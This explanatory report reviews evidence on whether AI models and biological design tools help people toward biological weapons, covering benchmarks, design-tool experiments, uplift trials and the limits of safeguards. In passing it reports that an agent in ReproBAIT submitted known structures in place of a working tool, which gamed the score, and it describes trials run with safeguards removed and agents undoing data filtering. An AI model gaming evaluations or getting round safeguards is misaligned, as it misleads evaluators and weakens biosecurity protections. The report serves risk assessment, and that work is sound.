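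AISI also set longer tasks. In one group, models wrote complete protocols, which AI graders marked out of ten. A mark below five meant that an essential part was missing. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of them carried out in a wet lab to check the marks. AISI says that checking its AI graders is still a significant focus of its work. In another group, models interpreted photographs of the kinds of problems beginners have in the lab, and in mid-2025 they beat experts at this for the first time. They did worse on a DNA design task, where they could find the necessary pieces in online databases but struggled to assemble them in the right order.

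### When a test stops being useful

A test is saturated when it no longer distinguishes between models. OpenAI thinks this may have happened to the know-how test and may soon happen to TroubleshootingBench, and it is considering retiring both. If GPT-6 Astra gets only six questions in 60 wrong on the know-how test, a better model has little room to score higher.

TroubleshootingBench looks different because even the generous score is only 63.5%. But the highest score achievable in practice can be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key contains mistakes.

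The latest results show how hard it can be to tell when a test is saturated. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology and on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. It saw no distinct step up in biological ability. The scores alone don't show whether models are no longer improving much at this kind of question or the questions no longer measure the improvement.

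A test can also stop being useful for decisions while it still separates models. OpenAI's warning level on the virology test is 31%, and the company already treats models that score higher as potentially dangerous, so a future score of 75% would not put a model in a different category.

### What a right answer leaves out

OpenAI concentrates on laboratory troubleshooting because it suspects hands-on knowledge is one of the main things novices lack. Written questions test only part of that knowledge. The person who wrote the question has already noticed what went wrong, picked out the relevant details and, in the virology test, listed the possible explanations. A beginner must do all this before a model can help, and also needs physical skill, materials, time and intent, which no written test measures. Trials with people can measure some of what written tests miss, particularly physical skill.

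Even full marks on these tests would not show that a model can design a novel weapon. Every question has an answer key, so someone already knew the answer, and a model could get them all right without having an original idea.

Some newer tests come closer to measuring originality by using unpublished results, although predicting the result of an experiment is easier than thinking of one worth doing. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of predicting biological measurements, three of them based on unpublished experiments, and it fell short of the warning level on all four. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect what the protein does. Its predictions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the results, against a warning level of 60%. OpenAI said the warning levels were difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

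OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra more directly. According to the company's account, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), it asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards would suggest new biological threats. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. This is the most relevant result so far on novel weapons, and it is reassuring, but it rests on the judgment of two people. They also kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, and an expert trying to create something new would press the model much harder.

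Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most of these results, including all four tests in the table, are about biology. OpenAI gives models a single rating for biological and chemical danger, but bases it on biological tests, which it prioritizes because the potential harm is greater. AISI's chemistry questions are therefore useful, though they cover general chemistry and laboratory technique and don't directly test knowledge about weapons.

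None of the scores above concerns radiological or nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information as one area of risk, and a single verdict on all four can't show how a model did on each. Public testing on nuclear weapons is difficult because much of what a serious test would ask about is classified. Most outside researchers could not write the answer key, and officials who could would not be free to publish it.

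Biology and chemistry are more open, but publishing hard questions about dangerous work, with correct answers, would help the people the testers are worried about. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for this reason. According to Turner, OpenAI withheld what its two pandemic experts found because publication could draw attention to harmful ideas. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is also public only in redacted form. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether the questions were good.

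Other details would be safe to publish, such as how many experts set the baseline and how the testers counted refusals. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a reporting standard called STREAM for chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to reports from spring 2025. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any one test, even counting those it met only in part, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's document on GPT-6 Astra gives the size of its expert panels for three of the four tests in the table, and both ways of counting refusals for all four. Without the information on refusals, nobody outside OpenAI could tell that the result of the know-how test depends on 16 questions the model declined to answer.

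## AI tools that design molecules, proteins and genomes

A test with an answer key can't show whether AI could help someone create a weapon that doesn't exist yet. More direct evidence comes from experiments with biological design tools, which work on structures such as proteins and genomes, and with similar tools that propose molecules. Researchers build these tools mostly to find medicines and vaccines, but a few published experiments suggest what the tools might be able to do if someone used them to cause harm.

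### How a design tool differs from a language model

A language model is trained mostly on text and produces text. A design tool is trained on biological or chemical data, such as the sequences and shapes of known proteins, and produces a new sequence, shape or molecule, generally without an explanation or instructions for what to do next. A specialist who knows exactly what kind of protein she needs may save months with such a tool, but a beginner may not know which tool to pick, what to enter or whether the output makes sense.

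The two kinds of model overlap. Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in sentences. Researchers can adapt some large biological models to so many tasks that Bengio and colleagues count them as general-purpose AI.

Safeguards built for chatbots work poorly on design tools. They depend on recognising a dangerous request, and people usually have to tell a chatbot something about what they want, whereas a request to a design tool may be little more than a shape and some numbers. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from the research organisation RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) argues that this makes rules written for language models a poor fit for design tools. Many of these tools also need only modest computing power and public data, so limits on advanced chips do little to control them, and nobody can recall a tool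 once its developer has released it openly.

A design tool's output is a proposal until someone makes and tests it. The model scores its designs using the same patterns it learned from its data to generate them, so its confidence in a design won't reveal a wrong prediction about how a protein will behave in a living cell. Researchers therefore usually make a batch of designs, test them and keep the few that work.

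### Toxic molecules on a computer and working viruses in a laboratory

The best-known warning about these tools dates from 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. Drug discovery researchers showed that a molecule-generating model built to steer drug candidates away from toxicity could be made to steer them towards it instead. This showed that a tool's peaceful purpose does not limit what it can generate. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so their paper did not show that the molecules were as toxic as the model predicted, or that anyone could have produced them.

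In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Bengio and colleagues described this as the first time generative AI had designed something on the scale of a whole genome, and stressed that the virus infects bacteria, not people.

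A success rate of one in 20 is impressive, because a genome has many parts that must work together and a small error can stop all of it from working. But this was a favourable case, because viruses of this kind have small, well-studied genomes and researchers can find out quickly and safely whether one kills bacteria. The result is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed with a more complicated virus, or one whose effects are harder to measure.

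*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that no available AI tool could design a new working virus from scratch. Within months, that was no longer true of viruses that infect bacteria.

### Where the 23% figure comes from

Bengio and colleagues also reported that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. The figure comes from an index that RAND built with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the assessors looked closely at 57 leading tools and rated 13 (23%) "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up.

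The assessors started with more than 1,100 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They chose the 57 for being at the frontier, so the percentage doesn't describe biological AI tools in general. They then judged how relevant each tool's capabilities were to misuse and how mature and available the tool was, and combined the two judgements.

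Because availability is part of the score, a tool can move up the index when its developer publishes it, even though its abilities haven't changed. That is reasonable for an index of risk, but it means the 23% doesn't measure dangerous ability alone. It also makes it less surprising that 61.5% of the Red tools (eight of 13) were fully open source.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, reports that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. If developers had been holding back their more dangerous tools, those tools should have been harder to get. A separate survey, which Bengio and colleagues cite, found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

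The index is most useful as a list of tools to examine first, and Zakaria says one of its uses is to help choose tools for deeper assessment. A Red rating does not mean that anyone has used the tool to make something harmful, or has shown that they could. The list also goes out of date quickly. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years, and RAND is now building a version that it can update continuously.

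### Whether developers can keep control of a tool

Some developers restrict access to their tools. Google DeepMind, for example, gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins. Such restrictions lose much of their value if outsiders can build equivalent tools. On 26 October 2026, AISI published summaries of two studies relevant to how well developers can protect their tools.

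*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could re-create biological tools from published descriptions. The researchers, from AISI and SecureBio, chose three tools of varying complexity. For the two simpler tools, the best agents' versions matched the originals on the specific function the researchers measured. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One agent's score suggested that it had, but it had submitted a collection of known structures instead of a tool that designs new ones. The researchers concluded that withholding a tool's code does not by itself control access to what the tool can do.

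This conclusion is convincing for simple tools but much less so for advanced ones. Only one of the three tools was closed to the public, and it was the simplest. The researchers gave the agents training data, which an outsider would have to find. They also saw moderate signs that the agents had memorized parts of the other simple tool, whose code is public, which would be impossible with a tool kept secret. Matching one function also falls far short of matching everything a tool does.

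However, developers have already released more capable models than the ones in the study. Rebuilding a complex tool mostly takes skill in programming and machine learning, which AI companies are working hard to improve in their models for commercial reasons. Restricting the most advanced tools probably still delays misuse, but it's hard to say by how much. Model refusals may also help a little, since one leading model declined the task and the researchers had to leave it out.

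Limits on access can't protect an open-weight tool, so developers of biological models have mostly tried leaving hazardous data out of training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested this with data on viruses in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Models trained without the data were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and about as good at everything else, and the effect was larger in bigger models. Most medical research would therefore lose little from this filtering.

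The protection did not last. AISI called the method "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training after a model's release). The study covered one family of models and measured what they could predict about viruses. Researchers have no established way to estimate how a change in that ability affects the risk of harm.

Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data on a given group of viruses to become good at predicting that group, and mostly did not pick up the skill from data on other groups. Controlling hazardous data might therefore protect more than controlling finished models does. *ReproBAIT* suggests the same, because its agents had the data they needed from the start. Researchers asked for roughly this kind of control in the February 2026 letter on biological data. But a lot of biological data is already public, so controls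 would mainly protect data that researchers have not yet collected or released.

Another option is to verify who uses powerful dual-use biological models. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends this because coding agents can help people undo data filtering. A RAND report from August 2026 goes further and proposes nine measures, including protecting tools and datasets and making dangerous materials harder to get. As Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out, some of those tools and datasets are also behind today's most exciting medical advances, so restricting them could also hinder medical research.

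### Whether design was ever the hard part

Many sceptics accept that AI can produce new designs but doubt that this makes much difference. Someone with a design still has to get equipment and controlled materials, then make, test and deliver the weapon. A new design could even make an attacker's job harder, because it may fail for reasons nobody has come across, whereas a known weapon has worked before.

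In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of language models and biological tools. They found the research to be at an early stage and often speculative, and saw no immediate risk from the tools of the time. Their review predates the AI-designed viruses, so it can't settle whether current tools pose a risk. Their criticism of the studies still applies, though, because most of the later evidence also stops well short of a weapon. Kapoor later signed the June 2026 letter in favour of screening DNA orders, which is consistent with the review's scepticism, because if the difficulty lies in making things, it makes sense to put the controls there.

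People on the other side reply that better designs reduce the number of tests needed, so design and testing are not separate obstacles. If one design in 20 works, as in the experiment with bacterial viruses, someone would need to make 59 designs to have a 95% chance that at least one works. If a better tool raised the success rate to one in five, they would need only 14. These figures assume that designs succeed or fail independently, which similar designs probably don't. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that tools can speed up research even though many of their designs fail, because testing a computer's designs takes much less time than producing designs by hand.

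Going from 59 attempts to 14 is a big help to a group with a good laboratory and skilled staff, but no help to a group that can't make even one attempt.

General models can also now operate the specialised tools. A user can describe a goal in ordinary language, and an agent can choose a tool, run it and interpret the results. RAND researchers who assessed seven frontier agents on this kind of work note that using biological tools successfully is widely thought to require deep expertise, and that agents may lower this barrier. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining agents with these tools could create capabilities that don't show up when developers test each one alone. The 23% figure doesn't account for such combinations, because the assessors rated only the tools.

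Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier chat interfaces make these tools to use, and could not say how the interfaces affect the overall risk. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says early studies show that AI helps substantially with computational biology but does not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory work.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different users in mind. A common view, which GovAI shares, is that language models raise the floor by helping people with little skill, while biological models raise the ceiling by extending what experts can do. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Mount, 2026), a summary of an expert roundtable held in June 2025, draws much the same distinction. The sceptics seem right about novices, who would get stuck long before the quality of a design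 mattered. They are less convincing about the few state programmes and other expert groups that can already make and test designs, because these groups could use better ones straight away.

Coding agents blur the distinction between floor and ceiling. If an agent can run a design tool, or build a simple one, a person with moderate skill gains some capabilities that used to be available only to specialists. That person would still have to do the laboratory work.

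### How far these results are from a new weapon

A new weapon would require a design that harms people, a physical version that behaves as predicted, and a way to produce and deliver it. None of the experiments here comes close to meeting all three requirements. The molecules from 2022 might have been dangerous, but nobody made them, and the viruses from 2025 worked but can't infect people.

Bengio and colleagues say that some models can generate designs for new pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. This is the most worrying statement in the published evidence on novelty, but it concerns only designs. These tools are also poor at predicting harm to people. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that biological models had only a limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease, which depends on the body's response as well as on the pathogen. The experiment with bacterial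 viruses avoided this problem because the researchers only had to see whether the bacteria died.

GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that designing a new virus with one of these tools and testing how harmful it is would probably be too dangerous and too costly. It suggests that governments instead regularly review the scientific literature for signs of dangerous capabilities.

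Public evidence on new weapons will therefore probably stay indirect, but it could still change a lot. The claim that design makes little difference to a capable group would be much harder to defend if the share of working designs for harmless viruses rose from one in 20 to one in two, or if AI agents began to rebuild the most complex design tools reliably.

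## Trials of how much AI helps people with biological work

A biological design does no harm until someone makes it, so the risk depends heavily on how much a model can help a person in the laboratory. To measure this, researchers have to give people a model and watch them work. They have run only a few such trials since 2023, mostly with beginners. Beginners with AI did far better on difficult biology problems at a computer, but in the largest laboratory trial they were no more likely to complete the work than beginners who had only the internet.

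### What a trial adds to a test

A trial shows whether people can ask a model the right questions and use the answers, which a knowledge test does not. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the model, so the two groups should be similar on average in ability and motivation. If one group does much better than luck would explain, the model is the likely reason. If people chose for themselves, the most motivated might all pick the model, and nobody could tell whether the model or their motivation had helped.

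Researchers often call these trials "uplift studies". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping that name and stating the AI system, the outcome, the participants and what the comparison group had access to. These details matter because trials that differ in them can have opposite results without contradicting each other.

Trials define "novice" differently. The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), admitted people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, about half of whom came from biological subjects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.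 The biology part of that trial required a college course in biology and excluded anyone with a degree in it.

The comparison group usually gets the internet without AI, so the trials measure how much AI helps compared with no AI, rather than with last year's models. This comparison is becoming artificial because search engines now answer many questions with AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the network and on each device, but four of the 76 people in their comparison group still reported using AI occasionally.

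Researchers also decide whether to leave safeguards on. A trial with safeguards off measures how much a model could help someone who had bypassed them. Leaving them on tests the product most people use, but if participants gain little, the reason may only be that the model refused to help.

Finally, researchers have to choose a substitute for making a weapon. Some set harmless laboratory tasks and see whether the experiments work. Others ask for a written plan of an attack and have experts score it. A written plan is closer to the actual threat, but it isn't tested.

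### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest laboratory trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

The trial's five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the virus was a kind that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials they needed.

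The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks, and the team had registered it in advance so that it could not choose another afterwards to suit the results.

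Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard of 0.05). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). That result is weaker evidence than such a P value would normally be, because AI may have affected who kept attending, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. When several tasks are compared, one of them will also look promising fairly often by chance.

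The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, people with AI were ahead at 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people pass through the stages in order, so a few able participants in the AI group would raise many of the figures at once. Still, the AI group probably did get further on average. Whether that matters depends on how much time people have, since someone still making progress after eight weeks might finish in twelve.

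### What four finishers against five can show

So few people finished that one more finisher in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

The main result was tested only for a benefit from AI, and its P value was 0.759. This means that if AI made no difference, luck would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI is useless. A small trial can easily produce a high P value even when the effect is real.

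The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that many more people would finish, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the actual results, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Five people in the internet group finished, so by a rough calculation, at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the same test to give a P value below 0.05. A new trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

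Because the main measure was so uninformative, the team also fitted a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks. This brings the number of estimates to three, and they are easy to confuse, especially because two of them happen to have the same upper limit.

| Estimate | Success with AI, relative to internet alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, all three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
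| Modelled, all three core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Modelled, a typical task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The modelled figures are above one, although the observed figure is below it, because the model assumes that the tasks have something in common. Under that assumption, the AI group's better results on most tasks are evidence that its poor result on the full sequence was partly bad luck. The assumption is reasonable, and the model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task. But the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a measure fixed in advance.

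The trial makes it unlikely that AI models of mid-2025 tripled beginners' chances. All three intervals include both no effect and a doubling, which is roughly the effect the team designed the trial to detect, so the trial can't rule out either.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%.

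The virologists did badly mainly because they greatly overestimated how easy beginners would find the work. Their two median forecasts imply that AI would raise success by a third, which is close to the modelled estimate, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply a doubling. The trial therefore casts more doubt on the virologists' sense of what beginners can do than on their view of what AI adds.

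Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems about right, since the trial could have failed to detect a doubling.

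### Bench skill and bad advice

The usual explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. If laboratory work depends on it, even a model trained on every textbook can't give people the knowledge that matters most.

The 2014 Nature editorial *A little knowledge* gives an example from physics. In the last decades of the twentieth century, Russian scientists reported a measurement of the quality of sapphire that laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce for years, which caused much mistrust. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied past biological weapons programmes, argued that their greatest obstacle was a lack of practical expertise, and that even generous funding rarely brought the expected results.

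Others think the tacit knowledge barrier is lower than it sounds, or is getting lower. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argued that information technology had already weakened parts of it. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object to treating all tacit knowledge alike. They say a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, so basic laboratory skill can hardly be rare.

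The number of graduates is weaker evidence than it seems, because those students had teachers. The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants had no teachers, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. But no more than 18% of either group succeeded at any of the three tasks that followed.

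*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) asks whether AI lowers the barrier of bench skill or only makes the explicit part of the work easier. In the Active Site trial, the models often got the explicit part wrong. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's notebooks and conversations, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published the findings in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026. They looked at a task in which participants had to make some choices that a good model could have made for them on a computer, and then do the work by hand.

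Sixty people got as far as asking for materials. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what these people had done in their last attempt, they found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had made bench skill look like the obstacle because it counted 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right materials. Many of them had also asked for several wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones.

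So bad plans stopped 31 people on this task, while another 17 had a workable plan but failed at the lab work. The 41% probably overstates the group's bench skill, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the lab. Counting failures in the AI group also can't show whether the internet group had fewer.

Hong and colleagues found other signs that the models were less useful than participants had hoped. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although that is often the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. Those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. As the weeks passed, people with AI thought it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, above any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by copying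 than by reading.

A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had similar difficulties. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless task, some using only the internet and others also using ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. The AI users seemed to do slightly better, but wrong answers sometimes delayed them. A trial of ten people was unlikely to support a firm conclusion. With five people in each group, for example, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as four successes to one in favour of AI about one time in ten.

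### Trials at a computer

If bench skill is part of the obstacle, AI should help more with work that doesn't require it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that it did. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and at SecureBio. Their participants worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. The models were of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so better AI does not explain why participants got more help here.

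Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong, although many of the questions gave no credit for a partly correct answer.

The gain is nevertheless large, and the interval is well above one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while virologists without AI scored about 22%. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

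The models often did better on their own than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, and novices using AI scored 25.3%. Participants must have asked poor questions or passed over correct answers in favour of their own. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring works on a test where the model is usually right, but it would have been a poor strategy for the Active Site participants whose model recommended the wrong materials.

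People with AI did better on every problem except a long virology one, where they scored 53.4% and people without AI scored 58.2%. Everyone had received the most relevant scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's main benefit, which would have been help with finding the right source. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because some refusals by the models and a mistake in the instructions also affected the result.

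The trial had few participants. Ten answered all the written questions, switching between working with AI and without it, and 47 others worked on the programming tasks, usually one each. Some had experience of testing AI models and probably got more out of them than most beginners would. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. Some of these people may have met a refusal and not mentioned it, so the share who got past the safeguards easily could be lower.

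### Trials of written plans

The earliest trials are now mostly of historical interest. In a study that RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack with or without AI models from the summer of 2023, and experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (P = 0.64). The models' refusals hindered some teams. At about the same time, OpenAI ran a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

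Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, is far larger. It had 527 participants, all non-experts, and about 140 of them were in the biology part. Some wrote a plan with a model from the start, and others wrote one using the internet and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. The biological part did not meet this standard and showed the least uplift of the four kinds of weapon. Only the radiological part met it, and Amazon says a retest showed no such gain after the company added protections.

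The standard makes a false alarm unlikely, but it could easily miss a moderate effect. The result is therefore good evidence that the model did not greatly improve beginners' biological plans, but weak evidence that it did not improve them at all. Amazon tested its own unreleased model, so the result may not apply to a stronger one.

Anthropic got a very different result with trained biologists and its Claude Mythos Preview model, which it restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. In a trial of 33 people with doctorate-level training, those with AI scored an average of 0.64 for their written plans and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant gain of 73%. But graders did not consider any of the plans fully viable. The scores are not probabilities of success, since a plan that is mostly right can still be certain to fail because of one serious mistake.

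Comparing the Amazon and Anthropic trials suggests that AI helps experts more than novices, and OpenAI's early figures point the same way. But Amazon and Anthropic used different models, tested different people and scored the plans differently, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the gap. A trial that gave novices and experts the same model and task would be a much better test.

### Whether experts matter more than novices

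Many critics think these trials study the wrong people. A beginner needs help with nearly everything and is likely to fail somewhere even with a very good model, but a trained biologist needs help with only a few things, so a modest improvement in AI could be enough. On this view, experts would become dangerous first, and a trial of novices would reveal the danger too late.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts, and that few people with the skill to make a biological weapon have ever wanted to. If enough people want to make one but lack the skill, a little help to novices could add more risk than a lot of help to experts.

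How much each group matters depends on how many beginners try for every skilled team, which nobody knows. Suppose a model raises everyone's chance of success by half. A skilled team might go from 30% to 45%, and a lone beginner from 0.1% to 0.15%. The team gains 15 percentage points and the beginner 0.05, so beginners would add as much risk in total only if 300 of them tried for every such team. These figures are invented, but skilled teams surely start with a much better chance. A successful skilled team could probably also cause more harm than a successful beginner, so even more beginners would have to try to add the same risk.

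The critics seem right that a reassuring result for novices is weak evidence about experts, who matter most for novel weapons. Trials of novices are still useful because they test a claim that governments and companies have made many times. They also have a clear measure of success, whether the novice completes a standard task, while success is hard to define for experts doing original work.

No laboratory trial of experts appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from ordinary research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that working researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This is some reason to doubt that AI helps experts much with laboratory work, but the researchers were doing legitimate science and the evidence does not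 come from a randomised trial.

A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that trials of expert teams are feasible but substantially harder than trials of novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and research with dangerous uses needs more oversight. He argues that researchers should start piloting them now. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also raises the possibility of testing people with more training, such as doctoral students.

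### How quickly a trial goes out of date

The models in the Active Site trial included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants got access to two later releases, GPT-5 on the 28th day and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, with one week left. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and its models are now several generations behind.

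In their reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and coped better with badly written questions. If all 60 people who asked for materials had received a workable plan, and had then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did receive one, about 25 would have completed that task instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, for the reason already given about who made the right choices. It still suggests that better advice could produce an effect on that task large enough for a trial of similar size to detect, even if people's manual skills stayed the same.

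Newer models could also help in ways this trial would not have detected. Participants were given the equipment and materials, and they could not study outside their sessions. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials, which most beginners would find very hard, but could also spend months learning with a model at home. The METR author says it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps people outside them.

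He proposes running a large trial about every six months, in addition to the quick tests that developers give each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to building a leading biology test, and took a team of four more than a year. He thinks finding people who can run such a trial is harder than paying for it. A six-month cycle would work for a company that can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, but it would not help with an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

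After seeing the 2025 result, the people surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about one more finisher than in 2025. The 2026 forecast looks low in light of the reanalysis, which most of them could not have known about. If a trial found a much bigger effect, with 25% of the AI group finishing compared with 5% of the internet group, their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

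## Hacking tasks and how fast scores are rising

Researchers can measure hacking ability much faster than they can run a laboratory trial, because a computer can present the task, run the model and check the answer. The usual test is a self-contained task in which a model has to find and use a security weakness in a practice system to get a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. Security specialists train on similar puzzles, called "capture the flag".

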